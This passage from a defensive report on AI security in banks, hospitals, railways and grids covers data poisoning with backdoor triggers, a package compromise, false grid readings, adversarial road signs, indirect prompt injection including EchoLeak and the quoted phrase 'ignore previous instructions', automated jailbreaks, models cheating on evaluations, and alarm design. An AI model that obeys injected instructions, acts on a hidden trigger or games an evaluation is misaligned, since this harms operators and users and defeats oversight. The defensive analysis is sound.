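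A drift alarm does little to distinguish tampering from ordinary change. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested poisoning on models for networks of connected devices, alongside a drift detector that tracks the model's errors. When the researchers changed labels, the alarms did not clearly coincide with the altered samples. The detector may also be open to attack. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors used with them, so operators should test both the classifier and the detector.

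There is little evidence that anyone has gradually poisoned the training data of a live service. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, mentions fraud detection as a possible target but lists gradual poisoning as a topic for future research. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning, though they describe their attack scenarios as projections, not documented incidents.

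### How many documents it takes

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Earlier poisoning experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of planted documents, so that a larger training set would dilute them, or on their number.

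They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The standard training set had about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the two smaller sizes, they also halved and doubled the amount of clean text. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

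They measured success by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poisoned share was

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

Poisoned documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data, more than 20 times their share of the largest model's, but the attack worked about equally well on both. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1 per cent of the data, as earlier experiments had assumed, the largest model would have required about 155,000 poisoned documents.

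The researchers also trained an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger's effect, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data.

The fine-tuning results matter more to most operators, because few train a language model from scratch. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on general tests as a model fine-tuned without poisoned data. A bank that checks only whether the model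 refuses ordinary harmful requests would therefore miss the fault.

These results are good evidence against relying on dilution, at least for simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion weights. They do not show that a trigger planted in the original training survives the safety training that suppliers normally do afterwards. It is also unclear whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action in a particular situation, would need more examples.

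### False medical knowledge

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied poisoning without a trigger in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They replaced part of The Pile, a public collection of training text, with medical misinformation written by a language model. Their 60 topics covered general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and they began by replacing 0.5 or 1 per cent of the relevant text, according to TechSpot. The resulting models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

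The researchers then tried less false text, replacing 0.001 per cent of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which cost $5 to generate. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes their finding that harmful content rose by 4.8 per cent. TechSpot reports that over 7 per cent of answers contained errors with this amount of false text, but gives no figure for an unpoisoned model, so it is unclear how many of the errors came from the poisoning.

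The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by its benchmark scores would not have detected the poisoning. Further instruction training did not repair the poisoned models.

Alber and colleagues estimated that poisoning a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. The estimate scales up both the articles and the training text by a factor of 20, so it assumes that the poisoned share of the text matters. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that fewer articles might be enough, but those results may not apply to false claims about vaccines. Such claims compete with many true ones, whereas little or no clean text contradicts a made-up trigger phrase.

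Alber and colleagues also built a screen that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. It caught 91.9 per cent of harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the screen's precision as 81.3 per cent, so about one in five items it flagged was harmless. That share would be larger in a hospital where harmful answers were rarer than in the test. The screen also depends on the database being correct and up to date.

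### What the experiments leave unknown about hospitals

Neither team attacked a deployed hospital system. Both put the false material into the training data themselves, so they did not test whether an outsider could get it past a supplier's filters. Both measured what models wrote, not what happened to patients. A hospital might also have its assistant search approved guidelines and have a clinician read the answers, and either safeguard may or may not stop a false statement. Neither experiment covers sepsis alerts that learn from tables of readings, which are a different kind of model.

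Abtahi and colleagues extend the idea to medical images. In their hypothetical case, an insider adds 250 poisoned images to a training set of one million, and the model misses early lung cancers in some groups of patients. Because the errors resemble known inequalities in care, nobody finds the cause for years. The scenario is plausible enough for a hospital to plan for, but it doesn't show how likely such an attack is. The language model experiments give firmer evidence that good results on standard tests do not rule out poisoning.

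### A compromised package

Attacks through software are much better documented. LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets programs use language models from many suppliers through one interface. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were available from 10:39 UTC for about 40 minutes, until PyPI quarantined them.

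LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used in its release process. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and apparently used stolen credentials to upload the malicious versions directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, also linked the attack to Trivy in a public notice that day. The attackers never altered LiteLLM's published source code, so a customer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

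The malicious code searched for passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials, and sent them to an internet address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. In one version, the code ran only when a program loaded part of the package. Willison (2026) explains in *24th March 2026* that installing the other version was enough to run it.

Daniel Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads of the two malicious versions in 46 minutes, according to Willison (2026) in *25th March 2026*. The number of victims was probably lower, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Hnyk also found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88 per cent of which would have accepted a malicious version. An operator could therefore have installed a malicious version without choosing to use LiteLLM.

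The quick discovery seems to have been partly luck. BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* credits Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, who noticed a crash. Sixteen minutes after the release of the second version, the malicious code had started about 11,000 processes and used up a computer's memory. BestHub is a weak source, and its timeline gives two different upload times, but its quarantine time roughly matches LiteLLM's account. If BestHub is right about the crash, code that stole credentials without crashing anything might have stayed available much longer.

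If a railway's maintenance assistant had used LiteLLM, someone with the stolen password to the railway's database could have poisoned the manuals that the assistant searches or the examples for its next fine-tuning. Removing the package would not have prevented this, so LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on the machine.

Downloaded model files carry a similar risk. Some file formats can run code when a user opens the model. Formats that store only data, such as the weights, prevent this, but the weights can still contain a hidden trigger, and nobody can reliably find one by inspecting billions of numbers.

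### Checking where components come from

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is an inventory of the components in a product. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to request one from suppliers of OT products that contain AI. With a complete inventory, a utility could have searched for the two LiteLLM versions within minutes, even if they had been installed as a dependency of another package. But an inventory doesn't show whether a component is malicious, and it soon becomes outdated if each installation downloads the newest version of every component. It may also omit the AI model, so the agencies want suppliers to explain where their models come from and where they run.

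Pinning helps with packages, as it does with hosted models. Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made installation were unaffected because it specified exact versions of its components. An operator can also wait a few days before installing any new release, which would have avoided this attack. However, waiting also delays security fixes, and it helps only if somebody else finds the fault in the meantime.

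A digital signature lets users check that a file came from the holder of a secret key and hasn't been altered since. LiteLLM began signing its ready-made installations after the attack. If users check the signatures, signing can stop an attacker who has stolen only the password for uploading files. It fails if the attacker also controls the signing process. It also doesn't protect against poisoned training text, because a supplier that doesn't know its model was trained on such text will sign the model anyway.

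LiteLLM also checked that its earlier releases matched their source code. A hospital can't check a downloaded model this way because it would have to repeat the training. It usually lacks the data and computing power to do that, and even a faithful repeat could produce slightly different weights.

Provenance records for training data show who supplied each item, when, and who changed it. If a bank learns that an intruder had access to a contractor's systems in May, it can find the examples the contractor supplied that month and retrain its model without them. But these records don't show whether the data is correct. If a hospital technician deliberately mislabels a scan, the record will still accurately name the technician and the scanner.

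### Limiting what new data can do

Operators can also keep a set of carefully checked cases where the retraining process cannot alter them, and test every new version on it. This is a good way to detect a general decline in accuracy, even a slow one, but it is weaker against targeted errors. If one payment in 20,000 goes to the shop that criminals have trained the detector to treat as safe, a test set of 10,000 random payments has a 61 per cent chance of containing none of them. Random cases are even less likely to contain a hidden trigger. When the bank refreshes the set, it has to check the new cases as carefully as it checked the originals.

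Filters that remove unusual records can catch crude tampering, but they can miss false records that a careful attacker has made look ordinary. In a hospital, they may also remove the records of patients with rare diseases, whom the model needs to learn about. Another defense, training on deliberately altered examples, did not consistently protect models against changed labels in the tests in *Online AutoML*.

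Operators can also limit the influence of any one source. Suppose a bank learns the usual payment at a shop from 100 accounts. If 95 accounts pay $50 and five controlled by an attacker pay $90, the average rises to $52, but the median, the middle value, stays at $50. The bank can also cap the number of training records it accepts from each account.

The results on poisoned documents suggest setting such a cap as a fixed number of records rather than a percentage. In a training set of one million records, a cap of 0.1 per cent lets one source contribute 1,000. That is four times the number of poisoned documents that worked against every language model Souly and colleagues tested, although an attack on a fraud detector may need more or fewer. Attackers with many accounts can get around a cap, and a low cap also reduces what the model learns from honest sources, such as a rural clinic that supplies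 all the records of a certain kind of patient.

Human review of training data before retraining offers limited protection. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls expert screening of whole training sets impractical and prohibitively expensive, and checking a random sample doesn't help much. If an attacker has planted 250 records among a million, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has only a 22 per cent chance of seeing even one, and may not recognise it.

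Reviewers can do better by focusing on records from new sources, changed labels, and cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Abtahi and colleagues propose running several different models and having clinicians examine the cases on which they disagree. They note that nobody has validated this approach or assessed its cost. It could also fail if all the models learned from the same poisoned records, because they might then agree on a wrong answer.

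A bank can still let retraining run automatically as long as a person has to approve each release. That person should see how the new version compares with both the original and last month's, and which sources have started supplying unusually many records.

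## How new attacks expose systems already in use

An attacker can also defeat a model without altering its training data or its software. A fraud detector that a bank approved in January may be easier to get past in December even though nobody has changed it. By then, criminals have had months to learn what it blocks. Researchers may have published a method that works against similar models, and someone may have turned that method into a cheap tool. The bank may also have connected the detector to a new app that lets outsiders send it inputs they couldn't send before.

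### Fraudsters who learn from refusals

Suppose a criminal with a batch of stolen card numbers wants to find the largest payment a fraud detector will allow at an online shop. A payment of $800 fails. With other cards, $400 goes through, $600 fails and $500 goes through. The criminal now knows that the limit is between $500 and $600, and three more attempts narrow it to a range of about $12. A real detector also considers things like the customer's location and past purchases, so the search takes longer, but the criminal can still use each result, including a refusal that saves a customer's money, to choose the next payment.

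Concept drift is usually accidental, but in payment fraud criminals cause it on purpose. Suppose a bank handles 1,000 payments a day between $450 and $500, of which 10 are fraudulent. If criminals who used to make larger payments move into this range and add 40 fraudulent ones, the fraudulent share rises from 1 per cent to 50/1,040, or 4.8 per cent, while the detector still scores these payments as it did before. The number of payments in the range has grown by only 4 per cent, so a drift test on the inputs will probably miss the change. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes this as the typical situation in fraud detection, where attackers keep their payments statistically similar to honest ones.

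Retraining can make a system vulnerable to an old attack again. Once criminals have given up on large payments, nearly all the large payments in the bank's recent records are legitimate. A new version trained only on those records may stop blocking large fraudulent payments, and criminals can then return to their old method. *FraudFox* (2026) describes a system already used in online retail that combines several fraud indicators and gradually reduces the influence of older evidence. If evidence lost a tenth of its weight every week, it would keep about 35 per cent of its original weight after ten weeks. Reducing that weight faster helps a system respond to new tactics but makes it more vulnerable to old ones that return. The paper reports lower losses after the system was introduced, though other factors may have contributed.

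### How fraud has responded to better defences

British figures show a large change in fraud where criminals use stolen card details to buy things online, by phone or by post. The table uses data from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* by UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body.

| Year | Cases | Total losses | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.44 million | £432.3 million | £300 |
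| 2024 | 2.83 million | £412.5 million | £146 |
| 2025 | 3.20 million | £423.5 million | £132 |

Criminals stole slightly less money in 2025 than in 2016, but in more than twice as many cases. UK Finance credits the lower average loss per case to stronger checks, including one-time passcodes that customers enter to confirm a payment. Criminals now trick customers into revealing these codes, then use them to make a purchase or register the card in a digital wallet. Which?, a British consumer organisation, writes that such checks deterred card fraudsters only briefly. It also suggests that criminals may be choosing smaller payments to avoid the banks' fraud defences. The figures reflect everything banks do against fraud, so they can't show how much of the change is a response to AI models.

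Some criminals persuade customers to make payments themselves, so they don't need to imitate them. The payment then comes from the right phone, with the right passcode. UK Finance notes that investment scams often start with small payments that don't look unusual, which makes the larger ones that follow harder to detect. Losses from payments that customers authorised themselves rose by 19 per cent in 2025, to £576.4 million, while losses from unauthorised payments fell by 5 per cent. Victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise they have been defrauded, and until then the bank's records may list these payments as legitimate.

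EBA (2025), a summary of a joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, describes a similar pattern elsewhere in Europe. Strong authentication, which EU law has required since 2020, reduced the types of fraud it was meant to stop. Fraudsters now often target exempt payments or manipulate customers into approving the payment. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require these checks. Some of that difference may come from other features of foreign payments.

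Criminals don't cause every decline in a fraud detector's performance. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), all the detectors tested got steadily worse over four periods. One was trained on 354,324 observations and then left unchanged, while others were retrained on 59,054 each. They declined at similar rates. The study found no significant change in P(y | x), the probability of fraud given the inputs, so it attributes the decline to a change in the inputs themselves. That may be right, but fraud is rare, and a test with few fraudulent cases can easily miss a real change in how fraud looks. The steepest decline also came when fraud became much rarer, which by itself lowers the share of alarms that are correct.

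Malware developers can learn what gets detected by testing their software on public detection tools before using it, and *Trident* (2026) cites research finding that they often do. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) reports older experiments on malware detectors in which the oldest model's detection rate was often as much as 15 percentage points below the newest model's.

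### False readings that agree with a grid's physics

Attackers can also falsify the measurements a system relies on. A grid's control room uses a state estimator, a program that combines readings from across the grid to calculate the voltages everywhere and rejects readings that don't fit. If a load forecast or an anomaly detector uses the estimator's results, a false estimate will distort its output too.

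In a simplified model of three stations joined by three identical lines, the flow on the direct line from station 1 to station 3 equals the flow from 1 to 2 plus the flow from 2 to 3. Readings of 70, 20 and 50 megawatts pass the estimator's check. If an intruder changes the last reading to 80, the two parts add up to 100 instead of 70, and the estimator raises an alarm. But if the intruder also changes the first reading to 100, the numbers agree again. Staff then think that two lines carry 30 megawatts more than they do, and might cut customers off to relieve lines that aren't overloaded.

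Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009 that this works for a grid of any size. Let z be the list of readings, θ the unknown state of the grid and H the table of numbers that links them, so that z = Hθ plus measurement noise. The estimator finds the state θ̂ that best fits the readings and raises an alarm if the leftover error, z − Hθ̂, is too large. An attacker who knows H can choose any false change c in the state and add Hc to the readings. The estimate moves to θ̂ + c, and the leftover error is

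(z + Hc) − H(θ̂ + c) = z − Hθ̂

The error is the same as before the attack, however large c is. Real grids follow more complicated equations. *AC False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2024) explains that carefully constructed readings can still leave the error unchanged, but that the attacker's main difficulty is working out the equations for the attacked state.

In the example, the operator could prevent the attack by securing any two of the three meters, because the third flow can be calculated from the other two. Additional meters at the stations would force the intruder to falsify more readings. *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (2024) describes another approach, moving target defence. The operator changes the electrical properties of some lines, so an attacker who prepared false readings with the old H will probably trigger an alarm. The changes can cost money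 if they move power away from the cheapest routes.

Attackers can also adapt. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) cites research on attacks that learn a grid's behaviour from past measurements, without needing a plan of the network. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) looks for false readings generated by a neural network, which may lack the noise of real instruments. An attacker who learns of that test could try adding noise.

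There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone deceiving a live grid's state estimator in this way. In the 2015 attack on Ukrainian electricity distributors, intruders opened circuit breakers remotely, which didn't require a mathematical model of the grid. The equation is correct, but an intruder with enough access to falsify many readings consistently may have easier ways to cause a blackout.

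### Road signs in the laboratory and on the road

For years, researchers have attacked sign-recognition models in the laboratory, using stickers that make a model overlook a stop sign or printed posters that it mistakes for real signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial car's recognition system.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how well such attacks work on ordinary cars. They reproduced three published methods for hiding signs from recognition systems, used two publicly available AI models to design the stickers, and drove four recent car models towards altered stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Not every car recognised both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, each tested three times.

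Only two combinations worked, a rate of 6.67 per cent, compared with the average of 51.6 per cent that the original papers reported when transferring their attacks to unfamiliar models. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, which missed the sign in all three attempts. The danger was therefore much smaller than the laboratory results suggested for most of the tested cars, but greater for this one, because both methods had worked less than half the time in the original tests.

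Wang and colleagues think part of the explanation may be that cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, then hid it for up to a minute. When they drove on, three of the four cars still reacted to the sign at the right place. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each, independently of the others, it hides the sign only 0.9^20 ≈ 12 per cent of the time. Memory makes it easier to create a false sign, because the attack needs to succeed only once. With a 10 per cent chance at each of the 20 moments, it would do so 88 per cent of the time.

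The memory explanation doesn't fit the results perfectly. The one car without this memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, while the car that failed had it. Differences between the cars' models probably mattered too. Three attempts are also few, because an attack that works half the time would fail all three in one test out of eight. The researchers drove at 5 mph on sunny afternoons and tested only hiding attacks on the cars.

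### Instructions hidden in documents

Attackers can manipulate a language model with instructions written in ordinary language, without special stickers or equations. In a direct prompt injection, the person using the system types the instructions in. In an indirect one, the attacker puts them in a document, email or web page that the system will read later. For example, someone could send a railway a parts catalogue containing a sentence in white text on a white background that tells any AI assistant to report that a worn brake part is safe. A technician who asks about the part may receive the false answer without seeing the instruction.

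In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that asks for, say, a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending the program's own command separately from the typed text, so that the database never treats that text as a command. A language model receives the operator's instructions and the catalogue as one sequence of tokens, with no such separation, and predicts what comes next, so he doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection.

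Operators can still make an attack harder by marking which text comes from outside, using a model trained to give priority to its operator's instructions, or adding a second model that looks for injected instructions. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" doesn't help much because an attacker can keep rephrasing them. Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that published defences did much worse against attackers who adapted to them.

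Microsoft had to repair such a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. The security firm Aim Security discovered the flaw and named it EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe how an outsider could exploit it with a single email. When Copilot retrieved the email to answer an employee's question, instructions hidden in it could make Copilot collect private information. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that attackers usually have the assistant put the information into a web address they control, so that opening the address sends it to them. EchoLeak didn't require the employee to click on the address.

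Reddy and Gujral report that the attack got past both Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions and its filter for removing suspicious links. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had released the fix by June. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The case shows that the attack was possible in a widely used product, but not how often criminals use such attacks.

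Willison points out that the danger comes from combining private data, text from outsiders and a way to send information out. An operator can create that combination without changing the model. If the railway's assistant reads only approved manuals, an outsider has to get instructions into those manuals first. Once the railway connects the assistant to staff email, anyone who knows an address can send it instructions. If the railway also lets the assistant order parts, those instructions can cost money or delay repairs. David C recommends that a model processing text from an outsider have no more power than the operator would give that outsider.

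### Faster discovery of software flaws

An AI system also contains ordinary software, and AI is making it quicker to find flaws there. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well language models perform tasks such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. One of its measures is the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, where length is how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newer estimate implies almost sixfold growth in a year, up from 2.8-fold.

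Two models then did better than the faster trend predicted. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average pass rates on AISI's expert-level tasks of 71.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.4. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network (described in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*). Both models now have successors.

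Attackers may soon be able to run models themselves that match today's closed models on cyber tasks. AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on these tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A supplier can block an abusive customer from a hosted model, but it can't withdraw an open model that people have already downloaded.

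Success on a simulated network doesn't show that a model could break into a real power company. A simulation may lack a real plant's old equipment, odd configurations and staff watching for intruders. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), an account of a British government trial, warns that tests in artificial environments give only limited understanding. AISI also found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so a high score may overstate a model's skill if the evaluators don't remove results obtained that way.

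Some evidence comes from real software. Mythos Preview reportedly helped find 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, according to RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. Their severity is not public, so the number alone isn't enough to judge how dangerous they were. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* adds that experts still have to check what the models find. If a model reports 500 possible flaws and most are false, checking them could slow down a small security team.

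Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first, and software makers may gain more from them than attackers do. Operators of old plants are in a worse position because patches can take months to install. Once a supplier releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, then exploit it in plants that haven't installed the patch. Leaving a working system unpatched becomes riskier as attackers get faster at this.

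### Why a model's flaws are harder to repair

Programmers can usually trace a software failure to particular instructions. For example, the program that receives readings for a load forecast might crash if a message is longer than 1,000 characters. A programmer can add a line that rejects longer messages, and testers can check messages of 999, 1,000 and 1,001 characters. If the check is correct, it works for every long message, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. Some software flaws are much harder to fix than this one.

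If a fraud detector wrongly accepts a stolen-card payment of $480, there may be no faulty line of code to correct. The detector calculates each payment's fraud score from many learned numbers, and the same numbers determine the scores of legitimate payments. The bank can retrain the detector on examples of the attack, but the new version may block payments close to $480 and still accept a stolen-card payment of $430, or two of $240. If retraining raises the fraud scores of all payments in that range, the detector will block more honest customers.

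Even a repair that works on most variations can fail against a persistent attacker. Suppose a repaired model blocks 95 per cent of the variations on an attack, and a criminal tries 50 of them. If their chances are independent, at least one gets through with probability

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

Related variations tend to succeed or fail together, so the real figure could be lower, but a criminal who learns from each failure can do better than guessing. Automated tools make it easier to keep trying. In February 2026, AISI introduced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a language model's safeguards across many different requests. The technique works against the best-defended systems. A supplier that only adds each newly discovered jailbreak to its training data will always lag behind such a tool.

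An operator can often reduce the harm with ordinary software outside the model. A bank can limit how much anyone may send to a new payee in one day, whatever score the detector gives. If a railway's assistant advises removing a part from the inspection schedule, the railway can require an engineer to approve the change first. David C favours such fixed limits over relying on the model to recognise malicious text. They are easier to test than a model, and a programmer can correct them if they are wrong.

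Limiting the number of attempts helps too. In the example above, a criminal who can try only five variations has a 23 per cent chance of success, down from 92. But criminals can spread their attempts over many stolen cards. A strict limit also blocks honest customers whose payments fail several times because of a mistyped address, so the bank has to decide how many of them it is willing to turn away.

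## Monitoring for attacks and misuse

Fixed limits reduce what an attacker can gain, but the operator still has to detect the attack. A bank that caps transfers at $1,000 a day can lose $1,000 a day for months if nobody notices. Drift tests may not help, because an attack can be a single request among thousands of normal ones. Operators therefore record what an AI system does and search the records for signs of attack or of misuse by their own staff.

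### What to record

Suppose the railway has connected its maintenance assistant to staff email and allowed it to order parts. It might keep these records:

| Record | What the railway keeps | What staff can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Component inventory | A list of the model, its tools and data, and any software that relies on its answers | Which services a compromised component affects |
| Versions | The model, system prompt and manuals in use at any time | Whether trouble began with a change |
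| Inputs and outputs | Each question, the passages retrieved and the answer | Where a false instruction came from |
| Tool calls | Each order or schedule change, including failed attempts | What the assistant did or tried to do |
| Access | Logins, and changes to permissions or manuals | Who could have altered the system |
| Network traffic | How much data left, and where it went | Whether information went to an unfamiliar address |
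| Identities | A separate account for each AI component | Whether a person or an AI component took an action |

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend most of these records for industrial plants. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary NIST draft, also recommends that operators log AI traffic separately from other traffic and keep track of dataset versions. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency advises monitoring the order in which AI agents act and the error messages from failed tool calls. If the assistant has failed to open the payroll database 20 times, the railway has good reason to investigate even though no data has leaked.

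Giving the assistant its own identity helps show who did what when something goes wrong. Suppose the assistant uses the login of whichever technician is working with it, and an instruction hidden in an email makes it postpone a brake inspection. The action is logged under the technician's name, and she has to convince her manager that she didn't postpone it. If the assistant has its own account, the action can be logged under both its name and that of the technician it was working for.

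*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project on applying existing identity standards to AI agents. The draft leaves basic questions open, such as whether an agent should keep one identity or get a new one for each task, and how to make the agent's logs tamper-proof. The project would cover an assistant that orders parts, but not one that only searches manuals and answers questions.

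A common way to reveal tampering is to store a short code with each log entry, calculated from that entry and the previous code. If someone later changes an entry, the codes no longer match. This doesn't help if the entry was false from the start. Booth and colleagues also ask how agents could log their intent. But an agent's stated reason comes from the same model that an attacker may have manipulated, so the parts database's own record of an order is better evidence.

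### From a log entry to a decision

CISA and ASD's ACSC illustrate monitoring with a model that predicts how much downtime equipment will need for maintenance. The model can read data from the plant but can't change anything there. The plant logs each prediction with its time and inputs, and flags unusual predictions using statistical process control, which sets upper and lower alarm limits. Staff follow the results on a dashboard, ideally within the screens they already use to run the plant.

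In an invented example, the model normally predicts about 20 hours of downtime a month for a generator, with a standard deviation of 3 hours, and the plant sets the limits three standard deviations away, at 11 and 29 hours. One morning the model predicts 41 hours. An engineer opens the log and finds that a bearing's vibration reading has doubled, so she measures the vibration with a handheld instrument. If the vibration has doubled, she schedules a repair. If it is normal, she checks the sensor and the access log. If a contractor's account changed the sensor's settings at 3 a.m., she calls the security team. The generator keeps running in the meantime because the model can't shut it down.

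If the predictions follow a bell curve, about 0.27 per cent of them will fall outside the limits by chance. A company that makes one prediction a day for each of 50 generators will get about one false alarm a week. The limits can also miss an attack. An attacker who wants a worn bearing to fail can hold its vibration reading at the usual level, which keeps the prediction near 20 hours. To catch this, engineers have to compare the reading with one from an independent instrument from time to time, even when there is no alarm.

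### Ten attacks in a million requests

One false alarm a week is manageable, but monitoring a busy AI system can produce far more. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attack, and a monitor flags 99 per cent of attacks and 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. In a million requests, it will flag about 10 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 will be correct.

The sepsis alerts had the same problem, but attacks are much rarer than sepsis. It is easiest to see how a further check helps by using odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that a request is an attack by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, which is 0.99/0.001 = 990:

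odds after one alarm = (1/99,999) × 990 ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

odds after two independent alarms = 0.0099 × 990 ≈ 9.8, or about 91%

The table compares several arrangements for the same million requests. In the last row, the operator checks only the 10,000 requests that lead to an action, such as ordering a part, and these include eight of the 10 attacks.

| Arrangement | Attacks flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
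|---|---|---|---|
| One check on every request | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| An equally good, independent second check | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
| A second check that repeats half the false alarms | 9.8 | 500 | 2% |
| One check, only on requests that lead to an action | 7.9 | 10 | 44% |

A second check is useful mainly if it is independent of the first. Two language models that read the same request may both flag a harmless question about testing an alarm. A rule that checks something else, such as whether the ordered part fits any of the railway's trains, is less likely to repeat the first check's mistakes. The second check only has to run on about 1,010 requests, so it can be slow or expensive.

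The narrower scope leaves two attacks unmonitored. The railway might accept this if those attacks can only produce text for a technician to read, but not if the text could reveal someone's private data.

Reducing false alarms would help much more than improving detection. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would catch one more attack in ten million requests, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.001 per cent would make about half the alarms genuine. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to learn how false alarms compare with the base rate of true ones, though operators may have only a rough idea of how often attacks occur.

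### How alarms affect staff

If each alarm takes 10 minutes to investigate, 1,010 alarms take 168 hours, or about a month's work for one person. If the million requests all arrive in one day, the operator needs 21 people working eight hours each. Staff who can't keep up will start closing alarms after a glance. If they recognise only 70 per cent of the real attacks among them, the effective detection rate falls from 99 to 69 per cent.

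The agencies warn that false alarms distract plant operators, which can lead to further mistakes and unnecessary shutdowns. They want false alarms to be rare, and alarms to give enough context to act on. They also advise putting AI monitoring on the existing control screens, but operators would then have to divide their attention between warnings about suspicious logins and warnings about boiler pressure. It seems better to send warnings of possible attacks to security staff first, and have them call the control room when someone there needs to act.

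The same goes for hospitals. At the Boston hospitals' rates, nurses would already answer about six false sepsis alarms for every correct one. They shouldn't also have to judge whether someone has tampered with the scores, but they need to be told quickly when to stop relying on them.

### What network monitoring misses

Most large operators already monitor their networks and devices for malicious software, unusual logins and unfamiliar connections. These tools might have caught the malicious LiteLLM packages as they sent stolen passwords to a new address. They are less useful when the attack is ordinary text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. A scanner may find nothing wrong with the email because it contains only words, and the agent may have permission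 to download files.

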